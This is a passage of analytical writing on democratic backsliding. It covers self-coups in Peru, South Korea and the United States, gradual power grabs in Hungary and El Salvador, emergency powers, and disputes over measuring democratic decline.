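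A president's formal powers seem to matter less than his actual control over the legislature and courts. Pérez-Liñán and Mainwaring found that democracies whose constitutions gave the president more power were, if anything, less likely to break down. They suspect this is partly a coincidence, because countries strengthened their presidents' constitutional powers in the same decades that democracy was spreading. A constitution also doesn't show whether the president's allies hold two thirds of the seats or whether the judges owe him their jobs.

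Zhu found that presidential democracies were among the regimes most prone to unconstitutional extensions of a leader's term. Part of that result may follow from the definition. Most prime ministers have no term limit and can stay as long as parliament supports them, so they have less reason to extend their terms unconstitutionally.

The hegemony study is the better evidence for enforcement, because it links the loss of checks to the loss of democracy. But ambitious presidents may seek control of the courts because they already plan to entrench themselves, which would make hegemony an early stage of the takeover and not an independent cause of it. Pérez-Liñán, Schmidt and Vairo tested for this reverse influence and report that their result held. Even so, a statistical adjustment can't fully separate a president's ambitions from the institutions he has spent years reshaping.

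The two studies are compatible. In the worked example, hegemony lowers *q*, and a sincere belief in democracy raises *v*. An attempted power grab becomes likely when both are low. Presidents who gained control of every branch through a landslide they had not engineered would be the most informative cases, but averages across whole political systems can't isolate them.

### States of emergency

An emergency can lower *q* suddenly. Many constitutions allow a leader to suspend rights, postpone elections or rule by decree during a war, disaster or uprising. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

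That is a relative increase. If a democracy would otherwise have a 4 per cent chance of eroding in a given year (an invented figure), an emergency would raise it to 7 per cent, and erosion would still be unlikely. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years, so the size evidently depends on choices in the analysis.

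In the earlier title, Lührmann and Rooney compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Democratic decline that follows an emergency may partly have another cause. A riot or an insurgency might damage democracy even if nobody declared an emergency. Or a leader who already wants to weaken the courts might declare one as a pretext, although the emergency would still help him.

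Leaders can misuse an emergency by taking excessive measures or by keeping their powers after the danger has passed. The V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding*, a briefing on the early months of Covid-19, drew on this research and judged 48 countries to be at high risk of democratic decline. One example was a Hungarian law of March 2020 that let Orbán rule by decree indefinitely. Parliament passed the law, as the restrainer might in Howell, Shepsle and Wolton's model.

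Leaders may not need to formally declare an emergency to use extraordinary powers. The Israel Democracy Institute studied five countries that had been stable democracies before they declined, and found that governments also used extraordinary powers that no law described as emergency powers, and used the language of emergency to present particular measures as urgent. Because the institute chose only countries that had already declined, its study can't show how often leaders use such powers and then give them back.

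Self-coups also do not require an emergency. Only about a quarter of the attempts that Chin and Wright recorded in democracies involved an emergency declaration.

### How widespread is the decline?

Estimates of democratic decline depend heavily on who measures it. The most widely used ratings come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg. Its *Democracy Report 2026* uses a dataset that covers 202 countries and territories and involves more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. According to the institute, nearly a quarter of the world's nations were becoming less democratic in 2025. The institute added ten countries to that group, six in Europe and North America, and says that democracy in the United States is deteriorating at unprecedented speed.

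Some of the report's most dramatic figures weight countries by population, including its estimates that democracy for the average person in the world is back at its 1978 level and that 74 per cent of people live in autocracies. By number of countries, autocracies lead democracies by only 92 to 87. Both methods are valid, but counting governments is better for studying how leaders behave, because the president of a huge country is still only one leader.

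Anne Meng, one of the researchers behind the term-limit data, and fellow political scientist Andrew Little have questioned whether the decline is as widespread as such ratings imply. They looked at indicators that require less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the decade they studied. They suggested that experts might be giving similar conduct lower scores because they have become more pessimistic, perhaps in response to alarming news about backsliding.

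Researchers at V-Dem disagreed, arguing that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of democracy and involve judgements of their own. An incumbent can lose an election he tried hard to rig, and a ruling party can win many fair ones. Little and Meng accept that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that only an expert would notice, but say the existing evidence doesn't establish this.

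The disagreement is hard to resolve because two explanations fit the same pattern of flat event counts and falling expert ratings. Leaders may have become subtler, as Bermeo's account of backsliding suggests, or experts may have become more pessimistic. The case for a decline is stronger in countries where visible events and expert ratings agree than in those where it relies on small changes in ratings alone.

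Term-limit evasion is one of the visible events, but Versteeg and colleagues still had to decide when talk of staying on became an attempt. Their data also can't settle the wider dispute, because a president who packs the courts and electoral commission but leaves on schedule counts as having respected the limit.

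## Self-coups and the people who had to cooperate

Success rates don't show how a leader's order succeeds or fails. A president can announce that parliament is closed, but other people have to lock the doors and keep its members out. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) explain in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* that he needs accomplices because his orders are illegal and the legislators or judges he is attacking won't obey them willingly.

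Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that self-coups succeed or fail depending on whether the armed forces back them. Chin and Wright write in Asia Times that most failures happen when military and party elites desert the leader. If the army alone decides the outcome, a president who has picked loyal generals has little left to fear. If his party matters too, he also has to worry about his own legislators and officials.

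### Peru in 1992 and 2022

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990, but his party had only a handful of seats in Congress. He could have built coalitions to pass his laws but chose not to. In 1992 he demanded that Congress approve decrees giving him extraordinary powers against terrorism. When it resisted, he shut it down. He needed soldiers to carry out the order, and they obeyed. According to Pion-Berlin and colleagues, they surrounded the building with tanks and kept the members out. The legislature that eventually replaced this Congress was compliant.

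Pedro Castillo tried something similar on 7 December 2022. Congress had been blocking his legislation and was due to vote that day on removing him. He announced that he was dissolving Congress and would have a new constitution written. Several of his ministers resigned, the armed forces and the police said jointly that they would not support him, and Congress met anyway and voted him out. Police detained him the same day.

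Peruvian judges have had trouble deciding what crime this was. In November 2025 a court sentenced Castillo to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days in prison for conspiracy to commit rebellion (Gestión, *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena*, 2026). The Supreme Court then agreed to hear an appeal and asked prosecutors when and why the conspiracy charge had dropped out of the preliminary investigation. In *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena de cárcel*, Romero Calle (2026) forecast in November that the judges would probably annul the conviction and order a new trial.

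Fujimori and Castillo both won elections, faced a hostile Congress and tried to close it. The army backed Fujimori and refused to back Castillo, as Pion-Berlin and colleagues would predict. But Castillo's ministers and Congress also turned on him within a few hours, so we can't tell whether the army's refusal caused his failure or only confirmed it. Fujimori's party was so small that losing its support would hardly have hurt him.

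### South Korea, 3 December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol, a former prosecutor general, won South Korea's presidency in 2022 by less than one percentage point and never controlled the National Assembly. The German research institute GIGA (2025) reports that planning for martial law began as early as March 2024. Yoon also appointed alumni of his high school to important posts in the army, police and intelligence service. Opposition legislators noticed, and from July some speculated that he was preparing to declare martial law.

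He did so late on 3 December. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) gives the times of much of what happened that night, and later testimony covers the minutes before the vote.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 22:46 | An air-control officer refuses to let the army's helicopters cross Seoul, the first of three refusals |
| 23:40 | The helicopters reach the Assembly, about 40 minutes late |
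| 00:50–01:00 | A general passes on an order to drag legislators out |
| 01:02 | All 190 members present vote to end martial law |
| About 04:30 | Yoon lifts the decree |

The cabinet had the earliest opportunity to object. Yoon called eleven of its members to his office shortly before the announcement, but several, including the prime minister, later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, adds that nine other members were either not invited or notified too late.

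The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, did some of what Yoon wanted. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, an English translation of the Constitutional Court's verdict, describes how Yoon called Cho six times and Cho ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. Some legislators had to climb over the wall, and others never got in. But according to Won, Cho didn't carry out orders to arrest legislators or to locate the politicians, journalists and judges on a list he had received. The deputy head of the intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, also ignored a call from Yoon asking him to help with arrests.

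The most important orders went to Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces. He told investigators that the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, phoned him at least ten times that night to demand faster action (The Korea Times, 2024). Kwak also said Yoon called him on a secure line and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough members had gathered to vote. Yoon denied this. Kim claimed he had told commanders to bring out *yowon*, meaning personnel, not legislators. The Constitutional Court accepted that Yoon gave the order.

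Kwak did not simply refuse the president's order. A week later, he told the Assembly that he had discussed with field commanders whether to fire warning shots or cut off the electricity. Lee Sang-hyun, one of his brigade commanders, testified that Kwak phoned him between 00:50 and 01:00 and repeated the order (asiae.co.kr, *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). The vote came at most twelve minutes after that call. If the helicopters had arrived on time, the soldiers would have had another 40 minutes to secure the building before most of the legislators reached it.

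Other officers stalled too. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who also had orders to remove legislators, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. Such delays might not have mattered if Yoon had sent thousands of soldiers, but he sent a limited force, and civilians were in its way. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, had livestreamed his journey to the Assembly and asked people to come and defend it. The crowd blocked soldiers from the main hall.

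Yoon and his generals disagree about how the operation ended. Yoon says he ordered the troops out as soon as the Assembly had voted. Kwak testified that he received no such order and withdrew them on his own judgment. Another officer, Oh, said he heard Yoon tell the head of the Capital Defense Command to keep trying to get in even if the motion passed, because Yoon could declare martial law two or three more times. This testimony, reported in Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*, makes Yoon's version hard to believe.

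### Removing Yoon from office

Eighteen of the 190 votes against martial law came from Yoon's People Power Party, which held 108 of the Assembly's 300 seats. The motion needed a majority of all members, or 151 votes, so the opposition's 172 were enough to pass it. But because of the eighteen, Yoon could no longer present the vote as a purely partisan attack. The party's other 90 members did not necessarily support martial law, since police were turning legislators away.

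Impeachment, by contrast, needed 200 votes, and the other parties had only 192. A first attempt failed when nearly all of Yoon's party stayed away. A second passed on 14 December, so at least eight of his own legislators must have voted against him. Yoon then stayed in his residence behind hundreds of security agents, who blocked a first attempt to arrest him. Investigators took him into custody on 15 January 2025, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April.

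A Seoul court sentenced Yoon Suk Yeol to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judges convicted him because he had sent troops to stop the Assembly from working. They did not treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself, because that might discourage presidents from acting in a real emergency. Prosecutors have asked the appeals court for the death penalty, and the court is due to rule on January 26, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

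In July 2026 the Supreme Court also upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest. On 4 December an appeals court gave him 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). His party still hasn't broken with him. Its leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, responded to the life sentence by defending Yoon's reasons for declaring martial law.

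### The United States, 2020–21

Donald Trump's attempt to stay in office lasted about two months and relied mostly on civilian officials. After losing the November 2020 election, he phoned and tweeted at election officials in states such as Georgia and Arizona to press them to reverse the results. He also pushed the Justice Department to say there had been irregularities, although courts had rejected his fraud claims dozens of times. He lobbied his vice-president, Mike Pence, to discard the results when Congress met to count the electoral votes on 6 January 2021.

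The officials whose help Trump needed to stay in office refused one after another. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, would not change the count when Trump called him on 2 January 2021. The next day, senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign together if Trump replaced the acting attorney general with someone more willing to help him. On 6 January, Vice President Pence wrote that his oath prevented him from deciding alone which votes to count. Trump told a rally to fight and to march to the Capitol, and the crowd broke in and interrupted the count. Congress resumed that evening and certified Joe Biden's victory.

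The armed forces had signalled much earlier that they would stay out. In June 2020 General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, walked with Trump across a square that police had just cleared of peaceful protesters. He later apologised in public, and Pion-Berlin and colleagues quote an account in which he told Trump, "I can never allow the politicization of the uniform." On 12 January 2021 the service chiefs declared that Biden would become president. The attempt had failed by then, so their statement is better evidence of what they would have done than of what stopped Trump.

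Trump never directly ordered troops to help him. The acting defence secretary, Christopher Miller, testified that Trump told him to do whatever was necessary to protect the demonstrators coming to Washington. Pion-Berlin and colleagues regard this as the closest Trump came to giving such an order. The military therefore never had to decide whether to refuse an order like the one Kwak received.

#### Was it a self-coup?

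Journalists and scholars have called the attack on the Capitol an insurrection, a riot, a rebellion and a legitimate protest. Pion-Berlin and colleagues call it an attempted self-coup because, in their view, the president organised an illegal and coercive attack on another branch of government to stay in power. Their case is weakest on his control over the crowd. They argue that he could have foreseen violence and that rioters understood his words as instructions, but he never told them to break in, and he has always denied inciting them. The House of Representatives impeached him for incitement and the Senate acquitted him. Prosecutors charged him in 2023 over the wider effort to overturn the result, but dropped the case before it reached a jury, after he won the 2024 election.

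Chin and Wright base the self-coup label on Trump's pressure on local officials and Pence, which avoids the question of what he meant the crowd to do. But asking a vice-president to misuse his role is not obviously coercion. The label fits best if we treat the crowd as the threat behind the request. Those who reject it still have to explain why Trump asked so many officials to discard the result of an election he had lost.

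### Did the army decide the outcome?

Pion-Berlin and colleagues compare nine attempted self-coups in nominally democratic countries. Presidents in Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru closed legislatures with military support. Presidents in Guatemala, Indonesia, Ecuador and Gambia lacked that support and failed. The exception is El Salvador, where President Nayib Bukele led armed soldiers and police into the legislature in 2020 to force approval of a loan. The army supported him, but he backed down a few days later, after the Supreme Court ruled against him.

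Some of the failures also don't fit the theory neatly. In Ecuador, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to remove the whole Supreme Court in 2005, and the army withdrew its support only after Congress voted to depose him. The generals may have been following Congress. In Gambia, Yahya Jammeh gave up power after neighbouring countries sent in troops. If soldiers desert presidents who are already losing, military support will predict success very well even where something else caused the failure.

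South Korea shows how hard it is to say whether "the military" backed an attempt. Yoon had a loyal defence minister and several cooperative commanders, and his soldiers occupied the election commission, which he wanted to search for evidence of fraud. At the Assembly, however, a few colonels and generals hesitated long enough for the members to vote. The army appeared to support Yoon at 23:00 but not at 02:00.

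Analysts disagree about who deserves credit for stopping Yoon that night. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* suggests that only military self-restraint stopped him. GIGA writes that he failed only because opposition parties and civil society resisted so quickly, though its own account says that a delay in moving the troops gave legislators time to enter the National Assembly. The Constitutional Court credited both the citizens and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. That seems right, because it isn't clear that either would have been enough alone. Soldiers willing to shoot could have cleared the crowd, and the soldiers' hesitation helped because the crowd and the legislators used the time it gave them.

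The American attempt supports Chin and Wright's emphasis on party colleagues. Pence, Raffensperger, the head of the Justice Department and many of the state politicians under pressure were Republicans. If Pence had discarded the votes, Congress and the courts would have faced a crisis before any general had to choose a side. Pion-Berlin and colleagues say that the attempt was bound to fail without military support. They are probably right, but party colleagues stopped it before that claim was tested.

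Which people a leader most needs depends on his plan. Closing a legislature takes soldiers, and a president who has them can do without much of a party, as Fujimori did. Reversing an election through official channels takes election officials and legislators, and he can hope to recruit most of them only from his own side.

### Principle, law or calculation?

Testimony about motives is unreliable here, because nearly all of it dates from after the attempts had failed, when having refused was an advantage. Kwak gave his account while he was under investigation, and he later faced charges. OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024) reported him saying that dragging legislators out was clearly illegal and that anyone who did it "would naturally be held legally responsible later". His explanation combines respect for the law with fear of prison,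 and he may not have separated the two himself.

South Korean officers had reason to fear prison if they helped Yoon. The Politic's *A Six-Hour Coup* describes the 1990s trials of Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, two generals who had become president after a coup, as a warning to the army. Stalling was also the safest choice for an officer who didn't know who would win. A slow commander could have blamed the delay on confusion if Yoon had succeeded, and could say he had resisted once Yoon failed.

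Some refusals are harder to explain that way. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, who had orders to drag out legislators and disperse the crowd, later testified that soldiers owe obedience only when their mission is to defend the nation and its people. Colonel Yoon Bi-na, legal director of the military's counterintelligence command, and all six of her colleagues objected to seizing the election commission's servers because it would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act. They told this to a commander who was working for the president, while the president might still have won.

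Won writes that Colonel Kim Moon-sang, the officer who delayed the helicopters, turned them back because the special forces wouldn't say clearly why they wanted to cross Seoul. He apparently needed no view about democracy to do this. He first refused nineteen minutes after Yoon's announcement, far too early to know how the night would end. By applying an ordinary airspace rule, he held up the self-coup for 40 minutes. Software built to approve every presidential flight would have let the helicopters through without that delay.

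In the American case, the best evidence of principle comes from officials whose refusal to cooperate hurt their careers. Rusty Bowers, the Republican speaker of Arizona's House, told Congress in 2022 that he had asked Trump's lawyers for proof of fraud, never received it, and would not break his oath. He lost his next primary. Self-interest doesn't explain his refusal very well, unless he misjudged his voters. Pence cited his oath too, but he also had legal advice that he lacked the power Trump wanted him to use, and he could have expected a long court fight if he had tried to use it.

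Refusal seems to depend heavily on how blatantly illegal the order is. Nobody is known to have stopped the drone flights over Pyongyang, which looked like an ordinary secret military operation. Cho Ji-ho was willing to close the Assembly's gates but not to arrest its members. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, written after Tunisia's army helped shut down parliament in 2021, recommends teaching officers what to do about orders that are "quasi-legal but undemocratic". If most people who refuse do so because the order is illegal, a leader who first obtains a plausible legal basis will face fewer refusals.

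Courts have since made cooperation look more dangerous. *Former President Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Leading Insurrection* (2026) reports that Cho received twelve years for his part in the insurrection and the former defence minister received thirty. In Peru, two of Castillo's former ministers received more than six years each, though Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026) reports that both remain free until the appeal. Future officers and ministers will have these sentences in mind, which will make them more likely to refuse and their motives for refusing even harder to read.

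### What the leaders' earlier restraint was worth

All four presidents reached office through competitive elections and did much of their governing legally. Fujimori tolerated Congress for almost two years and Yoon tolerated the Assembly for two and a half. None believed in pluralism firmly enough to keep practicing it once he judged the burden too great and thought he could escape it. Gretchen Helmke, whose work Pion-Berlin and colleagues discuss, argues that self-coups become more likely when the stakes are high and presidents believe, sometimes wrongly, that they can't reach a deal.

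The leaders may have sincerely believed that their opponents were wrecking the country. The opposition had proposed 22 impeachments of officials since Yoon took office and had cut his budget, and the Constitutional Court accepted that he must have felt a great responsibility to overcome what he saw as paralysis. But the judges said that democracy requires citizens to "acknowledge that opinions contrary to one's own may have equal value" (translated by Hong in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). The special counsel who investigated Yoon concluded in December 2025 that he had wanted to eliminate the opposition and monopolise power. The planning fits that conclusion better, since it began before the April 2024 election in which his party lost badly.

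If Yoon had judged his chances better, he might have dropped his plan, and South Korea would still have had no coups or attempts to extend a president's term since its transition to democracy in 1987. That record already omitted a plan for martial law in 2017. While the Constitutional Court was deciding whether to remove President Park Geun-hye, her defence minister ordered the plan to suppress protests if she was reinstated. The court removed her, so nobody learned whether she would have used it.

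## Gradual takeovers, and leaders who held back

A leader whose party holds two thirds of the seats in parliament can often get what he wants by a vote, and each step is at least arguably legal. He doesn't have to rely on officers to obey him, as Yoon did when he needed soldiers to get into parliament before it could vote. Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Nayib Bukele in El Salvador both won majorities of that size in elections they had not rigged. Their cases come close to a natural experiment, because each man suddenly controlled the institution that had limited him most.

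### Polarization, a captive legislature and small steps

Haggard and Kaufman's *Backsliding* breaks this kind of takeover into three steps. First, a country polarizes. People divide over identity as well as policy, centrist parties lose support, and a candidate who treats his opponents as illegitimate can win. Established parties that fear losing voters to him may start to help him.

The leader's party then takes control of the legislature. He can do a lot of damage from the executive alone, but he needs legislators to rewrite the main laws and institutions. A legislature controlled by his party stops investigating him. It can also approve his appointments, change the rules for judges, restrict the press and alter the electoral system. Haggard and Kaufman conclude that control of the legislature appears necessary, but not sufficient, for a leader to concentrate power in this way.

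Finally, he moves in small steps, each of which makes the next one easier. In a Democracy Paradox interview, *Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman on Democratic Backsliding* (2021), Haggard said that because the process is so incremental, "it's difficult to see where these boundaries are". Riedl, McCoy and colleagues add in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* that takeovers through a legislature are especially hard to recognise. A government can put harmful changes in the same bill as popular ones and point out that an elected majority passed it. The opposition still sits in parliament, so people disagree about whether there is any threat.

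The worked example with a leader and a restrainer shows why small steps help the leader. Suppose he splits an attempt that would leave the restrainer 15 worse off into eight steps that each leave her about 2 worse off. If she judges each step separately, she never opposes one, even when she is certain to win, because opposing it would leave her 3 worse off. She resists only if she recognises the first step as part of a plan.

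Haggard and Kaufman define backsliding as the deliberate work of "autocrats", so their theory takes the leader's aims as given. It doesn't cover whether he had those aims before he won control of the legislature.

### Hungary after 2010

Orbán began as a liberal. In June 1989, aged 26, he told a huge crowd in Budapest that Hungary should hold free elections and that Soviet troops should leave. He became prime minister in 1998, governed in a coalition, and left office after narrowly losing the 2002 election. But his first government had cut parliament's full sittings to one week in three, and after his defeat he told supporters that the homeland could not be in opposition. In a speech in 2009 he looked forward to fifteen or twenty years in which one large party would dominate Hungarian politics.

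In Hungary's single-chamber parliament, a two-thirds majority could change the constitution, and many important laws required one. Orbán did not have that majority in his first term, but in April 2010 his party, Fidesz, and its small ally won 68 per cent of the seats with 53 per cent of the party-list vote.

The governing parties started within three months, in July 2010, when parliament let them nominate Constitutional Court judges without other parties' agreement. In October the court struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay, and in November parliament took away most of its power to review tax and budget laws. The government also created a media regulator and filled the regulator's council with its own nominees, on nine-year terms. In April 2011 the governing parties passed a new constitution without any opposition votes. They enlarged the Constitutional Court from eleven judges to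 fifteen later that year, and in December passed an electoral law that redrew every district.

Hungary's retirement age for judges fell from 70 to 62 in January 2012, forcing out more than 200 of them. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled against the change that November, but successors already held many of the posts. In March 2013 parliament barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. Fidesz and its ally won another two-thirds majority in 2014 with 45 per cent of the list vote. Orbán stayed in office until he lost the April 2026 election.

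By 2010 Orbán had spent twenty years in parliament, including eight as leader of the opposition, and knew from experience how much a losing party depends on the winner's tolerance. This evidently didn't persuade him to tolerate his own opponents. He had described his goal while he was still out of office, so the corrupting effect of power doesn't explain much either. Most of his restraint before 2010 was probably forced on him. But losing in 2002 may also have changed what he wanted, in which case the younger Orbán may have been sincere.

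### El Salvador from 2021 to 2025

Bukele showed warning signs earlier. His left-wing party expelled him in 2017, while he was mayor of the capital, San Salvador, and he won the presidency in 2019 with hardly any allies in the Legislative Assembly. In February 2020 he staged an armed show of force in the Assembly, and the Supreme Court ruled against it. Soon after that ruling, he refused to obey the court's orders limiting detentions during the pandemic. He plainly resented the checks on him, but he couldn't remove them until his party won the Assembly.

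| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2021 | Bukele's party wins 56 of the Assembly's 84 seats |
| 1 May 2021 | On its first day, the new Assembly dismisses the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber |
| 31 August 2021 | A new law retires judges who are over 60 or have served for 30 years, about a third of the total |
| 3 September 2021 | The replacement judges rule that a president may serve two terms in a row |
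| 27 March 2022 | The Assembly suspends some rights after a wave of gang killings, and goes on to renew the measure every month |
| June 2023 | The Assembly cuts itself to 60 seats and adopts a formula that favours large parties |
| 4 February 2024 | Bukele wins re-election with about 85 per cent of the vote |
| January 2025 | The Assembly gives itself the power to amend the constitution without waiting for an election |
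| 31 July 2025 | The Assembly abolishes presidential term limits and extends terms to six years, by 57 votes to 3 |

The judges dismissed in May 2021 belonged to the chamber that had stopped Bukele fifteen months earlier. In September 2021, their replacements removed the first obstacle to his staying in power. Replacing the judges first also made each later step easier to defend legally, since Bukele could say in 2024 that a court had allowed him to run.

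El Salvador doesn't fit the third part of Haggard and Kaufman's theory very well. Dismissing an entire constitutional court in one evening was a large, obvious step. Bukele got away with it because he was extremely popular, and he grew more popular as the murder rate fell sharply. This is the "populism" route in Luo and Przeworski's model.

Bukele's popularity should also have made repression unnecessary, since he could have won fair elections for years. Yet in May 2025 police arrested Ruth López, a lawyer who had investigated corruption in his government, and the Assembly passed a 30 per cent tax on foreign donations to many civic groups. A leader who harasses critics he could easily defeat in an election may simply dislike opposition. He may also be preparing for a time when he is less popular and a successor could prosecute him.

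### The United States in 2025–26

During Trump's first term, Kaufman and Haggard's *Democratic Decline in the United States* compared the country with Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela. They thought American institutions might prevent a slide into elected autocracy, but they saw striking parallels in polarization and in how the leaders tried to exploit their office.

Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election already indicated that he did not accept opposition out of conviction. His second term is therefore more useful for learning which checks had been restraining him. One of these, the threat of punishment for a failed attempt to stay in power, weakened before he returned, when the Supreme Court ruled in July 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts.

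Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 2024, but only by small margins. Amending the US Constitution takes two thirds of both chambers and three quarters of the states, so Trump could not do what Orbán and Bukele did. He mostly acted alone. According to the V-Dem Institute, he signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, had already described a compliant Senate that stood by during Trump's first term. Trump could concentrate power as long as Congress didn't stop him, whereas Orbán needed Hungary's legislature to pass the measures that did so.

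#### Agencies, law firms, universities and opponents

On his first day back in office, Trump pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol. Within a week he had fired inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside the government, at at least 17 agencies. The V-Dem Institute also reports that the administration removed senior officials it considered disloyal from the Justice Department, the FBI and the Defense Department. More than 300,000 federal employees left during 2025, some through layoffs and some voluntarily.

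Trump also issued orders against law firms that had represented his opponents. Four firms sued, and four federal judges ruled the orders unconstitutional. Nine other large firms made deals with the White House, promising free legal work for causes it approved of. Universities were also divided. Harvard went to court after the administration froze more than $2 billion of its research funding, and won in September 2025, while Columbia paid over $200 million to settle. Like the restrainer in the worked example, each institution had to decide whether resistance was worth the risk, and several with good legal cases decided it was not.

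In autumn 2025 the Justice Department charged two of Trump's best-known adversaries, the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. A judge dismissed both cases that November because the government had unlawfully appointed the prosecutor.

The Trump administration has complied unevenly with the courts. According to the V-Dem Institute, it refused to follow some orders. When the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs in early 2026, he called the justices "fools" and imposed a 10 per cent global tariff under a different law. The institute regards this as circumventing the court. Looking for another legal basis after losing shows a lack of forbearance, but it is not the same as defiance.

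#### The case for presidential control

The administration argues in its defence that voters elect a president to run the executive branch, and that officials he can't dismiss answer to nobody. The Supreme Court largely accepted this on 29 June 2026 in Trump v. Slaughter. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed her removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The court voted six to three to overrule a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote that officials "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can remove them.

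Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, defends the ruling from the right and stresses that it gives the same power to any president. A future Democratic president could fire Republican commissioners too, so the rule at least isn't partisan in form. The power also has limits, since the court ruled the other way in a companion case about Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

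Critics reply that Congress designed these bodies to be independent. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump has also fired Democratic members of the agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products. The decision probably applies to most commissions that sue, regulate and judge cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

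The accountability argument is serious when applied to agencies and civil servants. Many democracies let elected ministers direct the bureaucracy, and a president needs control of his officials to keep his promises. But the argument doesn't support the measures against law firms, universities and political opponents, which are outside the executive branch. It also works only if somebody holds the president to account between elections, and in 2025 Congress, which had that task, rarely attempted it.

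#### How experts rate the damage

The three best-known assessments all record a decline in US democracy but disagree about its timing and depth. V-Dem lowered the United States from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 on its 0-to-1 Liberal Democracy Index. The plausible range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, so the drop is well outside the margin of error. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789 involved a larger fall. The V-Dem Institute calculates that a decline of this size took Orbán over four years. Its measure of legislative limits on the US president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, but its measure of judicial limits fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

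Bright Line Watch regularly surveys American political scientists. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that these experts rated American democracy at 67 out of 100 in November 2024, 53 in April 2025 and 60 in July 2026. In the latest survey, about 55 per cent of the 568 experts said the country had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41 per cent said it had unfair elections with weak checks. Nine in ten considered the Slaughter ruling a threat to democracy. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) shows a slower decline, from 93 out of 100 in 2005 to 81 now.

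Experts may be too gloomy. Little and Meng suspect this of such ratings in general, and Bright Line Watch finds that its own experts' forecasts have been too pessimistic. But it also tracks specific events that would indicate erosion, and 11 of the 37 on its list for 2025–26 had happened by August. They include federal investigations of at least five leading universities and a court holding part of the executive branch in contempt. Both the events and the ratings indicate erosion, so the decline is hard to dismiss as a change of mood among academics.

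#### The November 2026 midterms

Before the midterm elections, the administration collected voter data, ran error-prone citizenship checks and tried to restrict postal voting, according to CIVICUS's *USA* (2026). Republican legislatures also redrew districts. Democrats still won at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 of the 435 in the House, according to an estimate quoted in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). In North Carolina, where Republicans had drawn a map meant to give them 11 of 14 House seats, Democrats appeared to have won 10.

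Before the 2026 midterms, Trump had said he would accept only "honest" results. On election night he said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results, and PBS News' *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job,' blames Republican candidates* (2026) reports that he praised the Democrats' campaign. In the interview *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026), the political scientist Frances Lee argues that the vote worked as a normal check on an unpopular president. She also thinks the norm that losers concede is "reasserting itself" after 2021.

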